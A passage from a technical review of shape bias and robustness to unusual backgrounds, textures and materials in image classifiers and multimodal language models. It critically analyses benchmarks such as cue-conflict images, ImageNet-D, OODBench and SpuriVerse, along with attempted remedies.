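Gavrikov and colleagues tested multimodal language models on the 1,200 images with two tasks. In the question-answering task, the model chose one of the 16 categories from a lettered list. In the captioning task, it wrote a short description, and a separate text-embedding model assigned the description to the category with the most similar vector. Four of the 23 models didn't follow the instructions for the first task, which left 19. The table shows results for eight of them, in per cent.

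| Model | Shape bias, questions | Cue accuracy, questions | Shape bias, captions | Cue accuracy, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna 7B | 73.8 | 72.3 | 67.7 | 80.7 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3 | 89.3 | 73.2 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1 | 82.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 64.1 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4 | 85.5 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0 | 73.8 | 66.2 | 57.5 |
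| Emu2-Chat | 52.9 | 75.1 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4V (preview) | 47.9 | 69.8 | 53.6 | 52.7 |

The paper's range for question answering, 52.9% to 73.8%, excludes GPT-4V, which declined to answer about a tenth of the questions. All 19 models are far above ResNet-50 and far below people.

Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14, the usual encoder in these systems, has a shape bias of about 60%. Gavrikov and colleagues stress that most of the models exceed this. In question answering, 12 of the 19 models do, several by only one or two points. With about 1,000 usable answers per model, the standard error of a shape bias is about 1.5 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

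The captioning scores are harder to interpret because the scoring assigned every caption to one of the 16 categories, even if the caption mentioned none of them. A check with a language model found that 11% to 60% of captions, depending on the vision-language model, mentioned no category. Excluding these captions raises GPT-4V's shape bias from 53.6% to 62.9%.

These models date from 2023 and early 2024. More recent work with cue-conflict images has mostly tested image encoders, so it is unclear how much the multimodal language models of 2025 and 2026 rely on shape rather than texture.

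### Whether language raises shape bias

Comparing every model with CLIP ViT-L/14 is misleading because some of them use other encoders. InstructBLIP, for example, uses an EVA-CLIP encoder that already has a shape bias of 66%. Gavrikov and colleagues therefore also compared each of 11 models with its own encoder, used as a zero-shot classifier. Five models had a higher shape bias than their encoder, and six had a lower one. The average difference was 0.05 points.

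Only four differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Multiplying shape bias by cue accuracy gives the share of images on which a model named the shape, which can show how each difference arose. Changes are in percentage points relative to the encoder.

| Model | Shape bias | Images answered by shape | Images answered by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, Vicuna 7B | +7.4 | −4.3 | −10.2 |
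| LLaVA-1.5 13B | +4.2 | +1.4 | −4.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | −3.9 | −8.7 | −1.2 |
| Emu2-Chat | −9.5 | −14.1 | +3.0 |

InstructBLIP had the largest rise in shape bias, but it recognised fewer shapes than its encoder. Its shape bias rose because it lost even more of its texture answers, as in the invented model B. Only LLaVA-1.5 13B recognised more shapes than its encoder, and the gain was small. These results show that attaching a language model changes the balance between shape and texture, but the direction varies from model to model, so they don't support the claim that it makes a system rely more on shape.

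Training the language model further also made little difference. LLaVA-1.5 7B had a shape bias of 61.8% on captions when only its connecting network had been trained, and 61.4% when training was finished.

Language may still matter earlier, when the encoder learns from captions. CLIP ViT-L/14 has a shape bias of about 60%, well above the 45.4% that Gavrikov and colleagues measured for a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images, but the two encoders also differ in size and training data. CLIP's ResNet-50 scored only 20.8%, slightly below the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, so captions alone are evidently not enough to produce a shape bias. The labels used in later training also matter, since fine-tuning the 336-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet lowered its shape bias from 59.8% to 32.1%.

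*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some evidence that training with language can shift encoders from texture towards shape. On cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, standard encoders mostly relied on texture, while encoders trained with language guidance shifted markedly towards shape. However, the CLIP ResNets show that training with language does not always have this effect.

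### What reaches the language model

If a multimodal model merely passed on its encoder's zero-shot answer, the two would be wrong on the same images. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this with error consistency, which measures how often two models are right or wrong together, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}, \qquad c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

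Here c_obs is the share of images on which the model and its encoder are both right or both wrong, and p_1 and p_2 are their accuracies, counting only the shape category as right. The highest κ was 78.7%, for InstructBLIP with Vicuna 7B. With accuracies of 53% and 58%, this means that the model and its encoder agreed on 89% of the images and differed on about 11%. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, they differed on about 13%. Gavrikov and colleagues infer from the highest κ that at least 20% of decisions could differ, but κ is not a share of images. The language model does more than repeat the encoder's answer on some images, but not on most.

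Gavrikov and colleagues also examined the probabilities that three models gave to the lettered options. The models gave nearly all the probability to one option. If they had still been using both cues, the category indicated by the other cue should often have ranked second. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder supplies both cues and the language model effectively discards one.

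The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The second option is the conflicting cue more often than the roughly 6% expected by chance, so some trace of that cue remains. High confidence can also come from training on multiple-choice questions, which rewards answering with a single letter. The model must also be able to use both cues, because changing the question changes its answer.

### Steering by prompts

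The encoder receives only the image, so it produces the same vectors for every question about that image. Any change in the answers must therefore come from the language model, and when an answer switches from the shape to the texture, the vectors presumably contained information about both.

Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". They also had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the shape bias and accuracy from earlier prompts as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question, and other prompts produced values from 49% to 72% with little effect on cue accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so this range was possible on those images but doesn't predict what a new prompt would achieve on new ones.

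Prompts steered the models towards texture much more effectively than towards shape. Assuming cue accuracy stayed at 89%, the most texture-favouring prompt moved about 17 of every 100 answers from shape to texture, while the most shape-favouring one moved about 3 the other way. This is probably because these models already rely on shape by default, as neutral prompts often gave nearly the same results as prompts that asked for the shape. In the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people also barely changed their answers when told to attend to shape, but their shape bias fell from 96% to roughly 70% when they were told to ignore it.

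The images may also limit how far prompts can shift answers towards shape. When a model answers "elephant" to a neutral question, the elephant skin may have obscured the other object's outline, leaving little shape to recognise. This can't be the whole explanation, because adding random noise to the images, which destroys texture before shape, raised InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias to 91.7%. Moderate noise also increased the number of correct shape answers, so the model could recognise some of the shapes that prompts had failed to elicit.

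Using the word "pattern" in the prompt, which a thesaurus lists under both shape and texture, tended to move answers towards texture. A larger language model did not make steering easier in InternVL-Chat 1.2+.

### Criticisms of the measure

Cue-conflict images apply the borrowed texture to the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) describes a version with the background texture masked out. Masking raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures raises it on unmasked images. The usual test therefore partly measures how a model handles a misleading background.

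Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise the same objection and two others in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed textures also contain pieces of outline and colour, and the people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Their own test removes one cue at a time from ordinary pictures. They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail while keeping edges. They suppressed local shape by cutting each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. Shuffling a 3 × 3 grid disrupted the overall shape but left larger parts intact. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and two networks kept.

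| | Local shape suppressed |
|---|---|
| People | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 28% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 65% |

The same ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was suppressed and 83% when overall shape was suppressed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. They also report that models trained on both images and language came closest to people.

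The two treatments were not equally strong. By the study's own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. This difference may explain some of the gap between the 80% of accuracy kept after smoothing and the 28% kept after shuffling. Even so, a network that depended wholly on fine texture should have lost more than a fifth of its accuracy under smoothing.

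Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had people identify the cues and found that they often disagreed about the textures. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also object to the short list of answers, which can by itself change the apparent balance between the cues. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they named the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%. When they were restricted to the list, the figures were 20% and 30%.

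Kim and colleagues offer a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with separate images for each cue. They score shape and texture separately, each as the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all of a model's classes. The correct class therefore counts 1 if ranked first and 1/2 if ranked second. On the old images, two of three OpenCLIP encoders showed no significant preference for shape, but on the new images all three showed one. The encoders had classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, so the result does not directly apply to zero-shot classification.

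The new test measures how well a model recognises shape and texture separately, rather than which it follows when the two disagree. Its shape images come from classes such as "hourglass" and its texture images from classes such as "strawberry", and no image contains both cues.

### Shape bias and robustness to new surfaces

A preference for shape ought to help when an object's surface changes, but whether it does is a question for experiments.

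The original evidence came from networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues measured the networks' mean corruption error on ImageNet-C. This error is averaged over the benchmark's 15 distortions, and lower values are better.

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 |
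| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias was trained only on stylised pictures, and its corruption error was no better than the ordinary network's. It did better on noise but worse on most kinds of blur, on brightness and on JPEG compression. However, its accuracy on clean photographs was much lower to begin with, so the distortions reduced it by less. The clear gain came from training on both stylised pictures and ordinary photographs, which may have helped as much by making the training pictures more varied as by encouraging a preference for shape. Burgert and colleagues cite later work in which stylised training improved robustness independently of shape bias, and other work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted generalisation.

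Whether texture-biased or shape-biased models are more accurate on ordinary ImageNet depends on which models one compares. Kim and colleagues found that texture-biased models were more accurate among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, as Gavrikov and Keuper had reported in 2024, but that shape-biased models were more accurate among different architectures.

None of these tests changes what an object is made of. ImageNet-D has texture and material images, and Zhang and colleagues also list a "Stylized-ImageNet" score for the same models. All 20 classifier scores in that column correspond to a whole number of images out of 1,280, so they are probably the share of cue-conflict images on which each model named the shape, including the 80 images without a conflict, rather than scores on Stylized-ImageNet itself. If so, they are more useful here than shape bias, because a model can't raise them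 merely by giving fewer texture answers.

| Model | Cue-conflict images, shape named | ImageNet-D texture | ImageNet-D material |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 22.66% | 13.65% | 13.44% |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-trained | 42.34% | 12.25% | 13.79% |
| CLIP RN101 | 22.58% | 21.29% | 25.83% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 44.22% | 33.33% | 30.37% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.62% | 22.89% | 29.32% |

On cue-conflict images, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/32 named the shape almost twice as often as ResNet101, yet it did no better on ImageNet-D images with unusual textures or materials. CLIP RN101 named the shape about as often as ResNet101 but did much better on both kinds of ImageNet-D image, so its lead doesn't come from a better ability to pick out shapes under a conflicting texture. Gavrikov and colleagues measured a shape bias of only about 25% for CLIP RN101, yet it has an effective robustness of about 16 points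 on ObjectNet.

Across the 17 ImageNet-trained networks, the shape scores correlate at 0.59 with the texture scores and 0.44 with the material scores. ImageNet accuracy predicts both better, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.57. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy lowers the shape scores' correlations to about 0.3 and 0.2, which could easily be chance with so few networks. The test is weak and could have missed a modest benefit, because ImageNet-D contains only images that the surrogate models misclassified, and these networks all score between 8% and 19% on its texture and material images.

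The results for the five multimodal models seem to fit the idea better. MiniGPT-4 scores highest on the stylised images (69.88%), on texture and on material, and the other four models rank in nearly the same order on all three. But on ImageNet-D these models only had to reject the wrong answer that CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked highest. If Zhang and colleagues used this procedure on the stylised images too, any model whose mistakes differ from CLIP's would have an advantage on every set, whether or not it relied on shape.

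## Question-answering tests of multimodal language models

Whether a model looks robust or weak can depend on the question format. ImageNet-D gave LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 two names to choose from, and CounterAnimal gave them 20. In other tests, the model answers whether an object is in the picture, or describes the picture in its own words.

### How the format affects the score

A yes-or-no question such as "Is there a bench in this picture?" names the object, so the model only has to confirm that it is there. Guessing scores 50% if half of the correct answers are "no". Many models tend to answer "yes", which raises their scores on a test in which the answer is always "yes".

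On a question with k options, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 1/k, or 25% for four options. If the list of options is very long, a model may reply with a word that isn't on it.

A model asked to describe an image freely is very unlikely to name the right object by guessing, but its answers are hard to score. It may also describe the water in an image and leave out a bench that it would have confirmed if asked.

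Suppose a model recognises the main object in 90% of ordinary pictures and 60% of pictures with unusual backgrounds. When it doesn't recognise the object, it guesses. It then says "yes" to 90% of yes-or-no questions, and chooses at random from a list of names. If r is the share of pictures in which it recognises the object and g is the probability that a guess is right, its score is

$$s = r + (1-r)\,g$$

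All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Format | g | Ordinary pictures | Unusual backgrounds | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, answer always "yes" | 90% | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| Yes or no, half of each | 50% | 95% | 80% | 15 |
| Four names | 25% | 92.5% | 70% | 22.5 |
| Free description, marked perfectly | 0% | 90% | 60% | 30 |

The model is the same in every row. Solving for r gives (s − g)/(1 − g), which recovers 90% and 60% from any of these formats, but only if the tester knows g. In the first row, g is the model's tendency to answer "yes", which the tester can measure only with questions whose answer is "no". A tester who assumed g = 50% would conclude that recognition fell only from 98% to 92%.

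### Early tests of GPT-4V

*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images, with three other models on 13 datasets. The researchers asked "What is in this image?", listed all the class names, and had the multimodal models give a choice, a confidence score and their reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent on samples of up to 1,800 images from four of the datasets.

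| Dataset | Names on the list | CLIP ViT-B/16 | LLaVA-1.5 13B | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 7 | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 99.3 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 65 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 88.9 | 92.2 |
| DomainNet (six styles) | 345 | 58.2 | 37.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| TerraIncognita (animals photographed by camera traps) | 10 | 21.4 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 51.9 |

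Most of these datasets vary the style of the picture rather than the background or surface of an object. LLaVA did better than CLIP on the two short lists of names and worse on the two long ones, although its encoder is a larger CLIP model. The length of the lists may therefore have reduced its accuracy.

Han and colleagues also tested the models on images that CLIP had misclassified. On Office-Home, GPT-4V scored 77.4% on these images and LLaVA scored 40.6%. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with only two possible labels, GPT-4V scored 51.3% on a random sample but was right on all 157 of CLIP's failures for which it gave an answer. LLaVA scored 50.8% on the random sample and 2.8% on the failures. CLIP had probably given nearly every image the same label, so its failures all had the other one. GPT-4V could then score 100% by always giving the other label, and LLaVA would score close to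 zero if it usually gave CLIP's label.

Han and colleagues used an image generator, ControlNet, to make versions of three datasets in new styles, so that no model could have seen the images in training. Accuracy on the new Office-Home images was 72.2% for CLIP, 61.8% for LLaVA, 75.5% for GPT-4V and 79.4% for Gemini. Han and colleagues consider this evidence of GPT-4V's robustness, but GPT-4V and Gemini each scored about 13 points lower than on the original Office-Home images, while CLIP scored fewer than 6 points lower. Badly drawn images could explain part of this difference, since they would limit every model to a similar maximum accuracy and so lower the scores of the most accurate models more.

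The scores also leave out questions that a model failed to answer. GPT-4V answered only 1,238 of the 1,800 questions about the new Office-Home images. If the unanswered questions counted as wrong, its accuracy would be 51.9%, well below CLIP's. Han and colleagues list usage limits and network faults among the possible causes, and it would be unfair to count those failures as wrong answers. But they also suggest that unusual images may cause failures.

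A test that scores only the model's choice from a fixed list can mark it wrong even when it has described the picture correctly. For example, given a picture labelled as a guitar, GPT-4V described "a stylized depiction of a guitar" in its reasoning but then chose "person" from the list.

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The most relevant dataset is NICO++, which has photographs of animals and objects in different contexts, such as on grass or in water. Gemini scored 89.7% on it, CLIP 88.7%, GPT-4V 88.0%, LLaVA 84.9% and MiniGPT-4 63.1%. These are averages over all contexts, so they don't show how much an unusual context lowers accuracy.

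Some of the lowest scores are hard to explain as failures of vision. CogVLM, an open multimodal model, scored 98.3% on PACS but 6.6% on NICO++. MiniGPT-4 scored 94.5% on PACS but 0.0% on DomainNet, and InstructBLIP scored 0.3% on Office-Home, where guessing among 65 names would score 1.5%. These models most likely often gave answers that matched no name on the list. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4V and Gemini did well on datasets with many classes because they handle complex prompts well.

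The two studies also report different results for the same models. On iWildCam, another set of camera-trap photographs, GPT-4V scored 52.3% in the later study and 26.5% in the earlier one, while Gemini scored 68.2% and 34.3%. One reason may be the number of possible answers, reported as 206 in the later study and 323 in the earlier one.

On medical and molecular images, all the multimodal models performed close to chance. Zhang, Li and colleagues considered three explanations: the models misunderstood the question, their encoders missed the relevant visual features, or they had not learned which features go with which words. Adding expert background to the prompts helped little overall, whereas a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors did much better than GPT-4V or Gemini. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the models' failure to link features to words.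 However, the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of the task. The results also may not carry over to familiar objects, which the models have already learned to name.

### Unusual contexts and textures in OODCV-VQA

In *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested multimodal models on photographs of objects with unusual contexts and textures. Their test, OODCV-VQA, uses photographs from OOD-CV, an existing collection that groups them by what is unusual: context, texture, pose, shape, weather or something blocking the view. Another group contains ordinary photographs for comparison. Tu and colleagues used templates to write 4,244 questions, including 582 about photographs with unusual contexts and 712 about photographs with unusual textures. Of the 4,244, 1,400 ask whether an object is in the image, and the rest ask how many there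 are.

Each question also has a counterfactual version. For example, one version adds "once the bench has been removed from the scene" to the question of whether there would be a bench in the image, which changes the answer to "no". The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the 20 open models.

| Model | Yes or no | Counting | Yes or no, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4, Vicuna 7B | 56.29 | 34.02 | 41.44 |
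| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 99.81 | 56.80 | 62.44 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 95.84 | 65.58 | 98.58 |
| PandaGPT | 100.0 | 30.86 | 2.08 |
| Fuyu | 98.35 | 30.66 | 1.95 |

The correct answer to every ordinary yes-or-no question is "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100% without using the picture. The first column therefore doesn't by itself support Tu and colleagues' conclusion that these models understand unusual images well. They note that PandaGPT and Fuyu do answer "yes" nearly every time. The counterfactual questions don't show how well the other models recognised the objects, because the added clause reveals the answer. If a question says that the bench has been removed, a model can answer "no" without the picture.

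The counting questions have a similar weakness. The correct answer is "0" for 31.6% of them, and five of the 20 open models scored within a percentage point of what they would get by always answering "0". Higher scores, such as Qwen-VL-Chat's 65.58%, require some recognition. However, the main results combine the ordinary photographs with all the unusual ones, so they don't show how much accuracy fell when context or texture changed.

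GPT-4V scored 80.61%, but only on a sample of 100 questions chosen because all four versions of InstructBLIP had answered them incorrectly, so its score isn't comparable with those of the open models, which answered the full set.

### OODBench and objects at the edge of a scene

OODBench, by Lin and colleagues, has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about objects that are incidental to their scene or unusual in form. Lin and colleagues selected the objects as follows:

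1. They took photographs with labelled objects from COCO and LVIS, which show everyday scenes, and from nuScenes and Cityscapes, which show streets.
2. They had CLIP and BLIP-2 score how well each photograph matched the name of each object.
3. For each of the two models, they flagged an object if its score was below a threshold of 0.05 or if another name scored higher.
4. They put objects flagged by both models in a "hard" set and those flagged by only one in a "simple" set, then checked a sample by hand.

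With S(x, c) as the score for photograph x and name c, the rule in the third step is

$$S(x,c) < 0.05 \quad \text{or} \quad S(x,c) - \max_{c' \neq c} S(x,c') < 0$$

In practice, the threshold apparently determined which objects entered the set, since the number of hard items fell from 9,882 to 4,274 when Lin and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.005. Taken literally, the second condition would make the threshold hardly matter. It would flag almost every object in a crowded photograph, because only one name can score highest, and a name that scores below 0.05 is rarely the highest.

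For each object, the model answers two questions, such as "Does this image contain a bench?" and "Does this image not contain a bench?". The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the ten models. The last two columns split the hard questions by whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", and are calculated from the published accuracy and recall. For DeepSeek-VL2-Small and Qwen2.5-VL, the published precision and recall seem to be swapped, because they fit the published accuracy only in reverse order.

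| Model | Not flagged | Simple | Hard | Hard, answer "yes" | Hard, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 84.8 | 64.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 84.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 | 30.4 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 49.6 | 87.8 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 59.9 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 71.0 | 59.3 |

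Every model scored at least 20 points lower on the hard set than on the objects that were not flagged. Lin and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-VL did better on the hard set than on the simple one, while all the other models did worse.

They interpret the low scores on "yes" questions as missed objects, and warn that missing a pedestrian could be disastrous for a self-driving car. But a model that failed to see a bench would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, and get both wrong. LLaVA-NeXT correctly answered 85% of the questions whose answer was "no". When unsure, it often seems to have answered "no" to both, so its apparent ability to find the same objects depends heavily on the wording.

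Asking opposite questions doesn't correct for every bias. All the flagged objects are supposed to be in their photographs, so a model that always answered as if the named object were present would score 100% without using the images. Detecting this bias would require questions about absent objects.

Lin and colleagues also asked increasingly complex questions: whether two kinds of object are present, how many there are of each, and which is more numerous. A model gets credit for the comparison only if it also counted correctly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.8% on unflagged objects to 76.4% on hard ones for presence, from 48.3% to 36.0% for counting, and from 30.8% to 24.4% for comparison. Its accuracy on hard objects was between 75% and 81% of its accuracy on unflagged ones at each stage, so the hard objects didn't become disproportionately harder as the questions grew more complex, and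 counting and comparison were already difficult with unflagged objects.

As with the earlier sets, the selection may favour models unlike those used to make it. Lin and colleagues tested this by using GroupViT and LiT for the selection instead of CLIP and BLIP-2, which changed the accuracy of four multimodal models by at most 2.2 points. This is reassuring, though GroupViT and LiT also learned to match images with text and may share CLIP's weaknesses. The comparison with unflagged objects still exaggerates the drop from ordinary performance, because CLIP and BLIP-2 scored those objects highly.

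OODBench is mostly not a test of robustness to a changed background or surface. The bench in the swimming pool is the main subject of its picture, and the model has to work out what it is. In OODBench, the object may be a normal cup at the edge of a kitchen photograph. The question names the cup, so the model only has to find it, which may be difficult because the cup is small or partly hidden. CLIP's score for "cup" may be low merely because "refrigerator" and "oven" fit the whole photograph much better. Objects with an unusual form are closer to the cases of texture and material, but the benchmark's main results don't separate them from peripheral objects.

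### Cues that suggest a wrong answer

Two other benchmarks use pictures in which a misleading cue makes one of the wrong options tempting. *MM-SpuBench* (2024) has 2,400 multiple-choice questions and covers nine kinds of cue, including background, texture, colour and objects that often appear together. Most of its pictures come from ObjectNet, and the rest from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It uses pictures for which the 336-pixel CLIP ViT-L/14 guessed wrong but still ranked the correct class fairly high. For the ObjectNet pictures in the final set, the correct class had to be outside CLIP's top five guesses but within its top ten. The top-ten limit helps to exclude mislabelled pictures.

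GPT-4V then proposed the misleading cue on which the question and its options were based. One picture shows a boot in a bathroom. The question asks about the item standing upright next to the hygiene products, and the options are a container for liquids, a small piece of furniture, a personal hygiene accessory and a footwear object. Besides recognising a boot in an odd place, the model must find the right item from the description and match it to a vague category. LLaVA-1.5 is at a particular disadvantage because the pictures were chosen based on the errors of the CLIP model it uses as its image encoder.

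Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from the errors of a multimodal model instead. Their procedure was:

1. They put 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four existing benchmarks to GPT-4o, which answered 11,225 of them wrongly.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. An umbrella, for instance, may suggest rain in a picture taken in sunshine.
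3. For each case, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, keeping the question and the correct answer the same.
4. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

The third step makes this one of the few tests of multimodal models that check whether the supposed cue matters, but the check is noisy. With ten pictures in each group, a model whose true accuracy was 70% with and without the cue would still show a gap of 30 points or more about 11% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show such a gap about 29% of the time. Chance alone can't explain why 124 of 194 cases passed, but some probably passed even though the cue has no effect.

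The final benchmark contains the 124 original photographs and the 1,240 generated pictures with the cue. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on both, and on 1,240 ordinary questions from the same sources. The questions have different numbers of options, and guessing would score 40.7% on average. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models in per cent.

| Model | Original photographs | Generated, with the cue | Ordinary questions |
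|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0 | 24.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2 | 34.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original photographs, which shows that different companies' models tend to choose the same wrong answers. Because every photograph had already misled GPT-4o, the scores don't show that models usually do worse than guessing when a picture contains a misleading cue. GPT-4o scored 15.3% rather than the expected zero, which suggests that its answers vary from one run to the next.

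The generated pictures are better evidence about the newer models because they were not selected one by one for GPT-4o's errors. Even so, o3 scored 35 points lower on them than on ordinary questions. Part of that difference may come from the questions being harder even without the cue. The scores on the matching pictures without the cue would show how much, but the main results don't include them for o3.

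When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o that the picture might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them before answering, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 25.0%. The warned model was probably making better use of the picture, and not just avoiding the most obvious option, which is always wrong on these photographs. Avoiding the obvious option would work badly on ordinary questions, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 78.6%.

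Of the 124 cases, 37.1% involve the most eye-catching object in the scene and 33.1% involve objects that usually appear together. Two smaller groups cover background and physical properties such as texture and material, as when a model mistakes a scarf for a stuffed toy. Every model for which Yang and colleagues give separate results scored below 50% in both of these groups.

The newest commercial models in any of these tests are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini, all from the first half of 2025. OODBench dates from 2026, but the commercial models in its results are GPT-4o and Gemini. None of the tests includes a model released in 2026, so they do not show how well current commercial models recognise familiar objects with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials.

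## Experiments with remedies

Warning GPT-4o about misleading features more than doubled its accuracy on photographs that had misled it. Researchers have tried most other remedies on ordinary classifiers and CLIP-type models. These remedies change the training images, the model's weights, the input image, the encoder's features or the text that describes the classes.

### Augmentation, architecture and generated training images

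Data augmentation randomly alters training images to make them more varied. Zhang and colleagues tested four such methods on ImageNet-D, each with a ResNet50: training on Stylized-ImageNet; AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture; ANT, which adds noise designed to cause errors; and DeepAugment, which passes pictures through an image-processing network with perturbed weights. Accuracies are in per cent, and a lower corruption error is better.

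| Training of ResNet50 | ImageNet | Mean corruption error, ImageNet-C | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.82 | 81.74 | 10.22 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 63.42 | 78.45 | 8.81 |
| AugMix | 66.88 | 74.70 | 8.75 |
| ANT | 65.95 | 76.74 | 10.09 |
| DeepAugment | 66.54 | 70.31 | 9.37 |

All four methods lowered the error on ImageNet-C, but none raised accuracy on ImageNet-D, probably because they alter the whole picture and leave the object in its usual setting. If the benches in the original photographs are in parks, they are still in parks after noise or brushstrokes are added, so the network never has to recognise a bench anywhere else. Selecting test images that models got wrong also left little room for improvement.

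Changing the architecture had mixed results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a standard vision transformer with two later designs, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, accuracy rose on ImageNet and on ImageNet-D's background images but fell slightly on texture and material. Pretraining ConvNeXt on ImageNet-22K, a larger collection with about 22,000 classes, raised accuracy on all three groups, most of all on background.

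The largest gain on ImageNet-D came from generated training images. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet18 on ImageNet together with generated images that the surrogate models had classified correctly. These images came from the same pool as the test set. The fourth column below gives the ObjectNet accuracy expected from each model's ImageNet accuracy, based on the line through the 17 ImageNet-trained networks.

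| Extra training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ObjectNet, expected | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 21.7 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 24.8 | 10.40 |
| Generated pictures | 56.56 | 26.12 | 22.3 | 27.86 |

The rise from 8.60% to 27.86% is weak evidence of robustness. The training and test pictures share a generator, a list of prompts and a set of classes, so the network may have learned how Stable Diffusion depicts those classes. ObjectNet is a fairer test because its photographs are real. The first two networks score almost exactly what the line predicts on ObjectNet, and the third scores nearly four points more. Generated pictures therefore seem to have given the network a little effective robustness, which additional ImageNet photographs did not.

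This remedy requires only a long list of backgrounds, textures and materials to combine with each class, not knowledge of which background misleads the model. It is uncertain whether the remedy would help CLIP, because CLIP ViT-L/14 already recognised about 95% of the generated pictures.

### Worst-group accuracy

Most tests of remedies use Waterbirds, the set of birds pasted onto land or water, and report worst-group accuracy. A group is a combination of a class y and a background b, so Waterbirds has four. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any of them:

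$$\text{WGA} = \min_{y,\,b}\ \mathrm{acc}(y, b)$$

It prevents a model from hiding failures on waterbirds on land behind good results on landbirds on land.

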